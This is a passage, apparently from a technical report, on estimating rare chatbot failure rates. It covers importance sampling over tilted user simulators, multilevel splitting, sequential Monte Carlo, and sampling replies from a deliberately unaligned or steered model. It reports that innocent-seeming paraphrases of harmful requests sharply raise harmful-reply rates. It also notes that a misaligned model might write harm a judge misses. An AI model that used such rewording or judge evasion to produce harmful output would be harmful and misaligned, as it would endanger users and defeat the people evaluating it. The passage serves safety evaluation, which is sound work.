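The simplest fix is to tilt only the scenario, so that the ratio at every later turn is 1. In the two-group example, the weights then stay at 0.002 and 1.998 regardless of the conversation's length.

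The drawback is that, once the topic is set, the tilt does not make rare events later in the conversation more likely. Suppose a crisis conversation leads to a failure only if the user makes a particular remark around turn 30, and 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations contains that remark. If half the test conversations are about a crisis, about 5 in 10,000 include the remark. That is 500 times as many as under plain sampling, but far too few for a precise estimate.

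A compromise is to tilt only a few turns. If five turns are tilted and the weight at each has a mean square of 1.1, 10,000 histories have an effective sample size of about 6,200, however long the conversation is. Angell and colleagues do something similar within a reply: the steered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Xun and colleagues combined this switch with mixing in the original model's predictions, and found that the combination greatly reduced the divergence when it was high.

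However, the tester has to know which turns to tilt. Tilting the early turns makes sense if they decide where the conversation goes, but tilting only the first five turns does little to make a failure more likely if it depends on the user's mood in the last five.

A defensive mixture, which draws some conversations from the ordinary simulator and the rest from the tilted one, also prevents the collapse, provided the program chooses the simulator once per conversation. If half the conversations come from the ordinary simulator, 10,000 histories have an effective sample size of at least about 5,000, however long the conversations are. For this bound to hold, the tester must compute every history's probability under both simulators, even for histories drawn from the ordinary one.

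Training can also keep the proposal model close to the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* penalises the proposal model at every step for departing from the original model, and adjusts the penalty as the effective sample size changes. The experiments cover only replies to fixed prompts, but the same penalty could apply to a user simulator. It would limit how far the simulator can shift towards risky users, so the weights would be steadier but the tester would see fewer failures.

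### Dropping ratios that do not affect the outcome

A fifty-turn conversation has fifty replies to label. The reply at turn 10 cannot depend on what the user writes at turn 11, so its weight should include only the ratios through turn 10. The later ratios average 1 given the first ten turns, so including them would add noise without changing the expected value. Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced this method, called per-decision importance sampling, in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). Off-policy evaluation, a branch of reinforcement learning, uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform.

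The weight w(h) already has this property, because h ends with the message just before the reply. It is a mistake to compute a single weight for a finished conversation and apply it to all its labels. In the distress example, every label would then have a mean squared weight of 117, while per-decision weights give an average of about 26 over the fifty replies. If conversations vary in length, the tester adds up the weighted failures per conversation and divides by the average number of replies per conversation in real use.

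Per-decision weights cost nothing and introduce no bias, but they cannot help with late failures. The fiftieth reply still carries fifty ratios.

To shorten those products, the tester has to drop some of the earlier ratios as well. Marginalised methods replace the weight of the whole path with the weight of a summary state s, such as the user's current mood and the topic:

w(s) = p(s)/q(s)

This is the average path weight over all test histories that end in state s, so it never varies more than the path weight. Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou (2018) developed the approach for off-policy evaluation in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

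Leaving irrelevant turns out of the weight can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the chatbot fails at turn 50 if and only if at least three of the last five messages express distress, which happens in 0.86% of real histories. With the full weight, the 45 earlier ratios add only noise, and the tester needs nearly eight times as many tests as with plain sampling. With a weight that covers only the last five turns, the tester needs about a tenth as many tests as with plain sampling. Both weighted estimates use the same conversations and labels.

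In this example, the turns are independent, so the weight of the state is the product of its last five ratios. Normally, the tester has to estimate p(s)/q(s), for instance by running many untilted conversations and counting how often each state occurs. These runs need no judge, so they take less work than full tests. But if the state is very rare in real use, estimating how often it occurs is another rare-event problem.

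The drawback is bias when the summary leaves out something that matters. Suppose a failure also requires the user's first message to express distress, but the summary covers only the user's last five messages. The first message is distressed in 10% of real histories and 23.4% of test histories, so the estimate of μ is 2.3 times too high. Embeddings have the same weakness, as the garage conversations showed. Inspecting the weights would not expose the mistake, and they would look healthier than the correct ones.

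*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) used a related method to estimate how people would rate a new dialogue system from existing conversations with other systems. Unlike in a tilted-simulator test, the systems differ while the users' behaviour stays the same, so the users' factors cancel instead of the system's. The estimates agreed with human ratings better than earlier automatic measures did. However, an average rating is much easier to estimate than the rate of a rare failure, because every conversation contributes a rating and only a few contribute a failure.

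### Clipping and normalising the weights

A tester can also clip the weights, replacing every weight above a cap M with M. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) studied caps that grow with the square root of the sample size, which suggests a cap of about 100 for 10,000 draws. In the distress example with failures at random, this cap reduces the mean squared weight after 50 turns from 117 to about 26, but it also removes 14% of μ. After 100 turns, it removes 57%.

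Clipping can only lower the expected estimate, because weights and failure labels are never negative, so it can make the chatbot look safer than it is. The loss comes from failures in histories that the proposal sampled too rarely, which are the ones the tester knows least about. A tester who clips should at least report the estimate at several caps. If the estimate keeps rising as the cap rises, clipping is removing weight from failures that contribute substantially to it. A stable estimate is less informative, because it may only mean that the sample contains no heavily weighted failures to clip.

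Sawade and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights. This self-normalisation is necessary when the tester knows the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and its bias disappears as the sample grows, but neither property helps once the weights have collapsed. If one history carries nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to 1 if the chatbot failed in that history and close to 0 otherwise. For rare failures, self-normalisation can be worse than plain sampling even in short tests, as in Hesterberg's example with a 1% probability.

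### Splitting conversations instead of weighting them

Multilevel splitting avoids the per-turn ratios altogether. The simulator and the chatbot both run untilted, and the program copies conversations that are moving towards a failure. In the simplest version, with thresholds fixed in advance, a test works as follows:

1. Start M conversations and give each a risk score after every turn.
2. Stop each conversation that reaches the first threshold, and save its state. End those that finish without reaching it.
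3. Copy the saved conversations until there are M again, and continue each copy with new random choices.
4. Repeat this for each further threshold, of which the last is the failure itself.
5. Multiply the fractions that passed each stage.

In a test of crisis conversations, the first threshold might be that the user sounds low, the second that they sound hopeless, and the last that the chatbot gives a harmful reply. As in subset simulation, the fractions that pass each stage are multiplied, so five stages that each pass a tenth give a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the test ends at the first failure, this is the rate per conversation, and the tester still has to convert it into a rate per reply.

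*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to computer networks, gives the approximate relative variance for independent runs:

Σ (1 − p_k)/(p_k M)

where p_k is the probability of passing stage k. With five stages of 0.1 and 1,000 runs in each, this is 5 × 9/1,000 = 0.045, so the relative standard error is about 21%. Plain sampling needs about 2.2 million conversations for the same precision, compared with 5,000 runs here, most of which start partway through a conversation.

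The exact stage probabilities are not critical. In the ideal case, if every run takes the same amount of compute, stage probabilities of about 0.2 give the best precision for a given number of runs, and any value between 0.1 and 0.5 needs at most about 35% more runs for the same precision. The number of copies matters more. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) reports that a 1999 analysis by Glasserman and colleagues supports keeping the expected population stable across levels. With a pass rate of 10%, this means making ten copies of each survivor. Five copies would halve the expected population at every stage, and twenty would double it.

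The 21% error estimate assumes that the runs at each stage are independent, but copies share everything written before the split. Suppose a tester makes ten copies of each survivor in the five-stage test. Even if the opening of a conversation has no influence on what follows, the final 100 failures come from only about 33 different openings. If the opening matters, they will come from fewer openings, and the error will be larger than the formula indicates. The tester can repeat the procedure several times and compare the results, but the repetitions may all miss the same rare kind of opening.

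The simulation must also be able to resume from a saved state with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) stores a checkpoint with everything needed for a restart. For a chatbot, this would include the transcript, the simulated user's persona and plans, the chatbot's memory, and the contents of any files or tools. If any of these were missing, the copies would not continue the same conversation. Logged conversations can't be resumed this way because we can't sample new messages from the original user. Splitting therefore depends on how realistic the simulator is.

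Adaptive versions set the thresholds during the run, for example at the score reached by the top tenth of conversations. The tester doesn't need to guess them beforehand, but using the same scores to set the thresholds and compute the estimate can introduce a bias. For adaptive subset simulation, Wang and colleagues put this bias at order 1/N with N samples per level, so it is normally much smaller than the random error.

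Some versions also alter the copies to make them less alike. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* resamples the survivors of each level, then changes them in small, random, gradient-guided steps that keep them above the threshold. Copies of a conversation already end differently because each continues with new random choices after the split. Altering the earlier messages would be harder, because each change could make later replies implausible.

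### Sequential Monte Carlo and the choice of what to copy

Splitting is one form of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that extend a population of partial samples and periodically copy some and drop others. The general version can also use a tilted proposal. At each checkpoint, it resamples the histories in proportion to their weights and then resets the weights to be equal, which stops them from collapsing.

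In a tilted test, the ordinary histories have the large weights, so resampling by weight alone would copy them and drop the risky ones. The population would drift back towards ordinary use, undoing the tilt. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo avoids this by multiplying each weight by a twist function, which estimates how promising a partial sample is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains such functions for language models when the target depends only on the finished text.

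Liu and colleagues keep the original model and use a weighted ensemble, a method that began in physical simulation. Each of N partial replies starts with a weight of 1/N. At every checkpoint, the program sorts the replies into groups by a score, then redistributes them so that each occupied group has about the same number of replies, without changing any group's total weight. A group with 0.1% of the weight might therefore receive a tenth of the replies, each with a small weight. At the end, the program adds up the weights of the replies that failed.

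The estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the replies, so a poor score only adds noise, though it can add a lot. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on one prompt, for which it wrote a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000, and used 14,336 samples per estimate. Grouping stories by a toxicity classifier throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and grouping them at random was 0.18 times as efficient. The best of the three hybrid versions they list grouped stories by the model's internal activations first and by the classifier later, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. The classifier alone did badly because the first words of a story show little sign of how it will end.

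Even the best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions, which is larger than the probability it was estimating. The gains were also uneven on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For requests about illegal goods, 0.61% of the samples were harmful, compared with a true rate of 0.25%. For hate and harassment, 2.3% were harmful, fewer than the 3.8% that plain sampling would give. These experiments used single prompts. They confirm that the method can work without a proposal model, but they give little reason to expect the 400-fold saving of the ideal case.

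Samples from the weighted ensemble can be reused more reliably when testers change their definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story after sampling, which raised its true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused samples from two methods with learned proposals, the estimates were about 60% too low, because those proposals had concentrated on the original definition. Most versions of the ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true value. A chatbot provider that revises its judge's instructions could likewise relabel the conversations from a splitting run, although the run would have concentrated on failures under the old instructions.

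### A score that rises before the failure

All of these methods need a score that rises before the failure happens. The ideal score is the probability that the conversation will eventually fail, given everything written so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that this score is no easier to compute than the failure probability being estimated. At the start of the conversation the two are equal, and later the score requires a sum over all possible continuations. Training a model to predict the score is limited by the same shortage of failures as a pilot test.

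A useful score can be much cruder than this, because it only has to separate conversations that are likely to end in a failure from those that aren't. A yes/no verdict comes too late, because it gives every conversation the same score until the failing reply. The severity scale that OpenAI's judges use would be better if minor problems tend to come before serious ones.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines its levels by increasing severity, and its program, RARETRAP, chooses them as it runs. RARETRAP works on prompt-response pairs and produces samples at every level as well as a probability. Those samples could show how mild problems turn into severe ones. A weakness of using severity for conversations is that the most severe reply may follow a series of perfectly good ones.

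Lin and colleagues' forecaster is closer to what conversations require. After each turn, it outputs the probability that the first failure will come one turn later, two turns later, and so on up to a limit. The sum of these probabilities is the predicted chance of a failure within that limit and could serve directly as a splitting score. The forecaster's training also rewards predictions that rise steadily as a failure approaches. Lin and colleagues use it for early warnings and have not tested it in splitting.

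The forecaster's average lead of 2.41 turns would limit splitting. Suppose only 1 conversation in 10,000 reaches a point from which the forecaster can see a failure coming. A test that starts 1,000 conversations then has about a 10% chance of including such a conversation, and copying cannot begin until one appears. The earlier, slower part of the conversation needs its own score, perhaps based on topic or mood.

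*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026), by four of the weighted-ensemble paper's five authors, combines levels with learned twists. According to Xun and colleagues, it uses a classifier score as a curriculum, training the twist function on samples with progressively higher scores, so the function can learn before any sample has reached the target. They left the method out of their benchmark because it requires a continuous score and their tasks provide only yes/no labels. They argue that most unwanted behaviours have no natural intermediate signal, so testers have to design one carefully for each behaviour.

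When trained with only yes/no labels, the benchmark's older method for learning twist functions almost never beat simple fine-tuning on genuine examples with the same compute. It failed mostly on the rarest tasks, where it found few examples to learn from. This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from the score, although the tasks involved replies of at most 50 tokens from a very small model.

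Splitting also combines well with a tilt at the start. A tester could run the procedure separately within each scenario and add up the results, each multiplied by the scenario's real frequency. This would account for rare user situations through the scenario frequencies and for rare developments in the conversation through splitting. No published test of a chatbot seems to have tried this. The combination would still be of little use for failures that come without warning, such as the spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data. Such a conversation offers nothing to copy until the failure has occurred, so the remaining uncertainty lies in the chatbot's reply.

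## Rare replies to a fixed history

A history can look safe to a tester who samples only one reply to it. If the chatbot fails once in 10,000 replies to that history, a single reply will almost certainly be safe, and even a sample of 10,000 replies will contain no failure 37% of the time. Oversampling risky histories doesn't change these odds, because it doesn't change how the chatbot replies to each history. A tester can also apply importance sampling to the replies, by drawing them from a less safe version of the model and weighting each one by the real model's probability of writing it divided by the less safe model's probability.

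Sampling too few replies can also lead to the wrong ranking of models. In the repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got fewer than about 1,000 replies. With more replies, the order reversed.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Let p(y|h) be the probability that the real chatbot gives reply y to history h, and q(y|h) the probability that the less safe version gives it. The tester draws k replies from the less safe version, labels each one, and computes

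r̂(h) = (1/k) Σ v(yᵢ) Yᵢ, where v(y) = p(y|h)/q(y|h)

This is the same identity as for histories, so the estimate of r(h) is unbiased if the less safe version can produce every failing reply that the real model can. To get p(y|h), the tester runs the finished reply through the real model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

The weight v is a product with one factor for each token of the reply and none for the history. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that lengthening a fixed input adds no factors. For a reply of a given length, the weight therefore has as many factors after a fifty-turn history as after a single question, provided that only the final reply comes from the less safe version.

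In the ideal case, sampling from the less safe version requires far fewer replies. Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 replies, the less safe version fails half the time, and every failure is exactly 5,000 times as likely under the less safe version. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0002, and 100 replies from the less safe version are enough to estimate r(h) with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million replies for plain sampling.

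Real weights vary from one failure to another, because the less safe version prefers some ways of failing over others. *Iterative Unalignment* splits the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(r̂)/r² = [(1 − s)/s + D/s] / k

Here s is the share of the less safe version's replies that are failures, and D is the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by their squared mean. The first part is small when failures are common among these replies, so how well the method works usually depends on the second. If s is one half and the saving at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is 20-fold instead of 10,000-fold, D is about 250, which means the standard deviation of the weights is about 16 times their mean.

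### The test on 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. They made each model less safe by adjusting its internal activations while it wrote, without retraining it. They ran a version of the cross-entropy method on 10% of the requests to choose the strength of the adjustment, the share of the original model to mix in at each token, and the point at which to switch to the original model. Each model kept the same settings for all requests.

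With 1,000 weighted replies per request, most estimates were close to reference rates from 10,000 plain replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

At the lowest rates, the reference estimates are too noisy to show how accurate the method is. A reference of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single harmful reply, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Matching such a reference with 500 samples requires fewer replies, but the estimate may still be far from the true rate.

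The comparison also leaves out every request whose reference was zero, which is about 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. It therefore misses any weighted estimates that were far too high for these requests. The exclusion can also make accurate estimates look too low. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of getting a nonzero reference, and that reference would be at least ten times too high.

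A second test used harmless but leading questions, 20 that might draw excessive agreement and 20 that might draw invented facts. The language model GPT-OSS-120B judged replies from the two models under test, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for excessive agreement, the rarer of the two failures.

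The method needs access to the model's weights, so a commercial chatbot's provider can apply it but an outside tester who receives only text can't. It also relies on a judge, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful replies the judge fails to recognise. Their experiments cover only single requests to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. For a reasoning model, they propose weighting the reasoning and the answer together, even if the judge reads only the answer. The reasoning could add thousands of factors to the importance weight.

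### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also used the method to see how much r(h) depends on the wording of a request. Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and refused to paraphrase the other four. The paraphrases generally kept the original meaning and were not attempts to trick the model, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In an extreme case, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest paraphrase.

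The size of that jump is doubtful. No feasible number of plain replies could confirm a rate of 5 in a trillion, and an estimate can come out that low because the less safe version rarely fails in the way the real model does. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the difference. But plain sampling confirmed the effect is real. For each request in a subset of 100, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 plain replies to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply.

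| Model | Original wording | Riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A precise estimate of r(h) for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the situation it is meant to represent. Replayed logs already contain many wordings, but testers who write only one conversation for each scenario risk getting a result that depends more on the wording than on the scenario.

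Angell and colleagues then tested how well estimates for some wordings predict the worst case among others. If F(τ) is the share of histories with r(h) at or below a threshold τ, the chance that r(h) exceeds τ for at least one of n new histories is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and reliably predicted the worst case in the other 70%. Because they split the paraphrases at random, most requests had wordings in both parts, so the test shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but not that they carry over to new requests.

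### Iterative Unalignment

It is hard to know how to adjust the model to produce a failure without examples of that failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September 2026, describes a method that trains the less safe version by changing the model's weights and starts without any failing replies.

The training maximises a substitute signal that is separate from the definition of failure and is informative even when no reply has failed. If a failure means that a certain word appears, the signal is that word's log-probability averaged over the steps of the reply.

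The effective sample size sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained copy close to the original. After each batch of 128 replies, the program divides the effective sample size by the number of replies and compares the result with a target. It strengthens the penalty if the ratio is below the target and relaxes it otherwise. Until 10% of the replies show the event, the ratio covers the whole batch and the target is 0.5%. After that, the ratio covers only the replies with the event, and the target is 10%. Only the later target can strengthen the penalty, because the ratio for all 128 replies is always at least 1/128, or about 0.8%. *Iterative Unalignment* warns that a high ratio doesn't guarantee a good proposal. The ratio can be high even when a whole way of failing is missing from the batch.

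The experiments cover 319 events, with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. None is a safety failure as a judge would define it. In 246 events, a particular token appears in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. In another 63, a profanity score exceeds a threshold, and in the other ten, three given tokens appear in a fixed order or in any order.

Such simple events made it possible to check the estimates. At every step of an ordinary reply, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it then picks another. On average, the sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance equals the probability that the reply contains the token. About a million replies gave reference values with errors of around 1%, even for events near 1 in a billion.

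The study measures the error of an estimate r̂ of the true value r as |log₁₀(r̂/r)| and reports the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. This suits safety work better than the mean squared error, under which an estimate near zero is only 100% wrong. The mean squared error can also be small if the rare, huge overestimates don't occur during the evaluation.

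In 50-token replies by GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability of a single-token event to within a factor of ten, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Counting training, the gain was about 950-fold, and it stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy and reply length shown for these events. But a factor of ten is a loose standard. For an event of probability r, plain sampling meets it after about 3/r replies, compared with about 100/r for a 10% standard error.

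The other events gave much smaller gains. With training included, the largest gains were 35-fold for three tokens in order and 11-fold for three tokens in any order, and plain sampling took less computation in six of the ten cases. For a profanity event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000, the method needed 64 samples instead of 34,858. But GPT-2 Small can generate 34,858 ten-token replies in under three minutes, less time than the training takes.

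Training is a bigger obstacle for a test with many histories. On Gemma-2, with a fixed prompt and ten-token replies, training took about 45 minutes per event on one A100 graphics processor, so 10,000 histories would take about 7,500 processor-hours. Angell and colleagues' approach is far easier to scale because it uses one setting for all requests. But it needs representative examples to build the less safe version, which in the main test were sets of harmful and harmless requests, and some failures to tune it. *Iterative Unalignment* left the approach out of its comparison for this reason.

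Chatbot failures also lack a signal as convenient as the probability of a word. *Iterative Unalignment* suggests using a step that must precede the failure, such as an agent issuing a delete command before it destroys data. In a small test of mismatched signals, a copy trained to produce one token still gave useful estimates for some events that required additional tokens or could occur with different ones, though the error grew with the mismatch.

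### Combining reply weights and history weights

Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations but haven't tested it. The first user message comes from real data, a user simulator writes the later ones without any tilt, and the less safe version writes all n replies. A judge labels the whole conversation, and a failure receives the weight

Π p(a_t | past) / q(a_t | past)

with one factor for each reply a_t. The average of the weighted labels estimates the failure rate per conversation, not per reply.

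A tester who also tilts the users multiplies this by the scenario and user-message ratios from the history weight. Every tilted turn then adds another ratio, so the weights can collapse as they do for tilted users. A simpler plan is to let the real chatbot write all the earlier replies and use the less safe version only for the reply under test. The earlier factors cancel, and the weight of a failure is

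w(h) · v(y)

The average of this weight times Y is μ, because the reply weights recover r(h) for each history and the history weights recover that history's real frequency. The method also works for logged histories. It is less useful when a failure results from the chatbot's own earlier mistakes, because those mistakes remain as rare as they are in real use.

Weighted replies also change which histories to oversample. The best proposal is proportional to p(h) times the square root of the average of v²Y for that history, and that average equals r(h) when the replies are plain. Weighted replies address the main problem in the three-group example, which was rare failures in ordinary histories. Suppose a single weighted reply has a relative variance of 500 in the ordinary and distressed groups, and the tester keeps plain replies for the crisis group. The number of tests needed for a 10% standard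 error then falls from 980,000 to about 14,000, and the ordinary group's share of the tests falls from 83% to 15%.

This calculation is optimistic. A relative variance of 500 corresponds to a 20-fold saving at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but in the ordinary group it would mean a 2,000-fold saving at a rate of 1 in a million. Angell and colleagues' references can't be used to check whether that is achievable. The tests would also require more compute, because both models have to process each weighted reply.

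### Extrapolating between two models

A tester can also avoid weights by blending the real model with the less safe version. At each token, the program averages the two models' scores in a set proportion. The tester starts with blends that are mostly the less safe version and gradually raises the real model's share. The tester measures the failure rate for the blends that fail often, plots its logarithm against the real model's share, and extends a straight line to 100% to estimate the real model's failure rate. This method needs only a pass or fail for each reply, so it can work with any judge, and no single reply can dominate the result.

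Extrapolating along a straight line can miss a kind of failure. Suppose the real chatbot openly helps with a dangerous request in 2 of every million replies and gives a subtly wrong medicine dose in 20 of every million. The less safe version openly helps in 20% of replies but gets doses wrong no more often. In every blend that fails often enough to measure with few replies, nearly all failures are open help with dangerous requests. Extending the line to the real chatbot therefore gives an estimate of about 2 in a million, when the true rate is 22 in a million. The curve bends before it reaches the real chatbot, but only where failures are so rare that the tester would need tens of thousands of replies to notice.

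Importance sampling also works poorly for the same chatbot. If the weights are uniform within each kind of failure, an open failure has a weight of 0.00001 and a wrong dose has a weight of 1. In 10,000 replies from the less safe version, the tester has an 82% chance of seeing no wrong dose, in which case the estimate is about 2 in a million. Otherwise, the estimate is 100 in a million or more. Unlike the extrapolation, the importance sampling estimate is correct on average and will approach the true rate as the tester samples more replies.

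To show that such a method can estimate r(h), researchers have to compare its estimates with known rates, including some for failures that the two models produce in different ways. Sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones is too easy a test, because an extrapolation that puts every rate ten times too low would still rank the prompts perfectly.

### Forecasting the riskiest history

Researchers can also extrapolate from a small set of histories to a large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluation set to forecast the highest r(h) among the much larger number of queries in a deployment. The method converts each rate into a score, −log(−log r), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the expected rate for the riskiest query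 in 10,000 or 100,000. The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest query in 100,000 would therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, even though a test with one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

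Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that another model had written to draw out information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the maximum over 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve method.

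Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring r(h). It sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and looked for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the rates were much higher, and a rate that is already high cannot grow much. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the rates with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later built such a method.

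The forecast assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest queries continue the pattern of the ten highest scores. If 1 in 50,000 queries belongs to a different kind that always causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the forecast will not account for them.

The highest r(h) differs from μ, but the same line shows how much of μ a small evaluation can miss. In the example above, the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries account for about nine-tenths of μ. An evaluation of 1,000 queries contains about one of them, so measuring r(h) more precisely for the sampled queries would hardly improve the estimate of μ.

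### More replies or more histories

How many replies to take per history depends on where the variance comes from and on what a history costs. Let B be the variance of r(h) between histories, V the average variance between replies to the same history, and C the cost of producing a history, measured in replies. With k replies to each of n histories, the variance is (B + V/k)/n and the cost is n(C + k). For a fixed budget, the best number of replies is

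k = √(C · V/B)

rounded to at least one. Extra replies are worth more than extra histories when histories are expensive and similar in risk.

In the three-group example, suppose every history in a group has the same failure rate, the tester draws histories at their natural frequencies, and producing a history takes as much compute as producing forty replies. V is then about 119 times B, and the best k is about 69. The tester needs about 189,000 histories instead of 8.3 million, and total compute falls by a factor of about 17.

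Now suppose that 1 in 100 crisis histories always leads to a failure and the others never do. The average rates are the same, but B is about 100 times larger. The best k is about 3, which saves only 7% compared with single replies.

Sampling replies from a less safe version of the chatbot reduces V but not B. If it cuts V to a twentieth at no extra cost per reply, the total cost falls by almost another factor of four in the first case and by about 10% in the second. The large effect of paraphrasing suggests that histories with similar content can differ widely in risk, which makes the first case doubtful for real conversations.

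A pilot study can help distinguish the two cases. If the tester samples two independent replies to each history, the share of histories where both fail estimates the average of r(h)². With 10,000 crisis histories, the tester should expect about one double failure in the first case and about 100 in the second.

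## Checks on a reweighted estimate

Most checks on a reweighted estimate measure how unevenly the weights are spread. They can expose a bad proposal or a mistake in the weight formula, but they can't show whether histories that never failed in the test would fail in a larger one. A single evaluation can therefore pass every check and still miss half of μ.

### What the weights reveal

**Average weight.** The average weight in the sample should be close to its expected value, 1. With n draws and an effective sample size of n_e, its standard error is about √(1/n_e − 1/n). An average many standard errors from 1 suggests a mistake in the weights, a proposal that leaves out much of real use, or weights that have collapsed. If the proposal leaves out a kind of history that makes up 1 in 10,000 of real use, the expected average falls only to 0.9999, which is too small a drop to notice. The tester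 has to do this check before dividing the weights by their sum, because that division forces the average to 1.

The same check works for any feature with a known frequency. If 5% of real histories have more than 20 turns, those histories should carry about 5% of the total weight in the test. The check can expose errors that cancel out in the overall average.

**Effective sample size.** The effective sample size over all draws ignores which draws failed. The version for failures alone is

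n_f = (Σ wᵢYᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²Yᵢ

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* divides n_f by the number of failures, which gives 1 when all observed failures have the same weight. For rare failures, the relative standard error is about 1/√n_f, so an n_f of 60 means a standard error of about 13% of the estimate. Since n_f is another way of writing the standard error, it fails to detect the same problems.

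**Largest share.** A tester should also check how much of the estimate comes from the most heavily weighted failure. If that failure contributes 40%, n_f is at most about 6, and the estimate would fall by 40% without it.

**Pareto shape.** The standard error can be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that the sample variance is inherently unreliable for judging whether importance sampling has converged. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, show why with a simple pair of distributions whose weights have infinite variance. The sample variance was always finite, but it grew as they added draws, and the estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

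Vehtari and colleagues examine the upper tail of the weights. From S draws, they take the largest S/5 or 3√S weights, whichever is fewer, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values. Its shape parameter k measures how slowly the tail falls off. The weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and no finite mean if k is 1 or more. They also replace the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier.

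In their simulations, this smoothed estimate was still useful when the fitted value, written k̂, was between 0.5 and 0.7, but not above 0.7. The current threshold also depends on the number of draws. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as

k̂ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7)

and credits it to a 2024 paper by Vehtari and colleagues. This works out to 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for more than about 2,200.

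For rare chatbot failures, k̂ has two weaknesses. First, a defensive mixture makes the variance finite by design, so a low k̂ is expected. Second, most of the largest weights belong to replies that did not fail. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a second fit that accounts for the outcome Y, but when Y can be zero, they multiply the weight by √(1 + Y²). If Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this raises the weight of each failure by 41% and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the largest weights hardly change. A tester would learn more from fitting only the weights of the failures, if there are enough of them.

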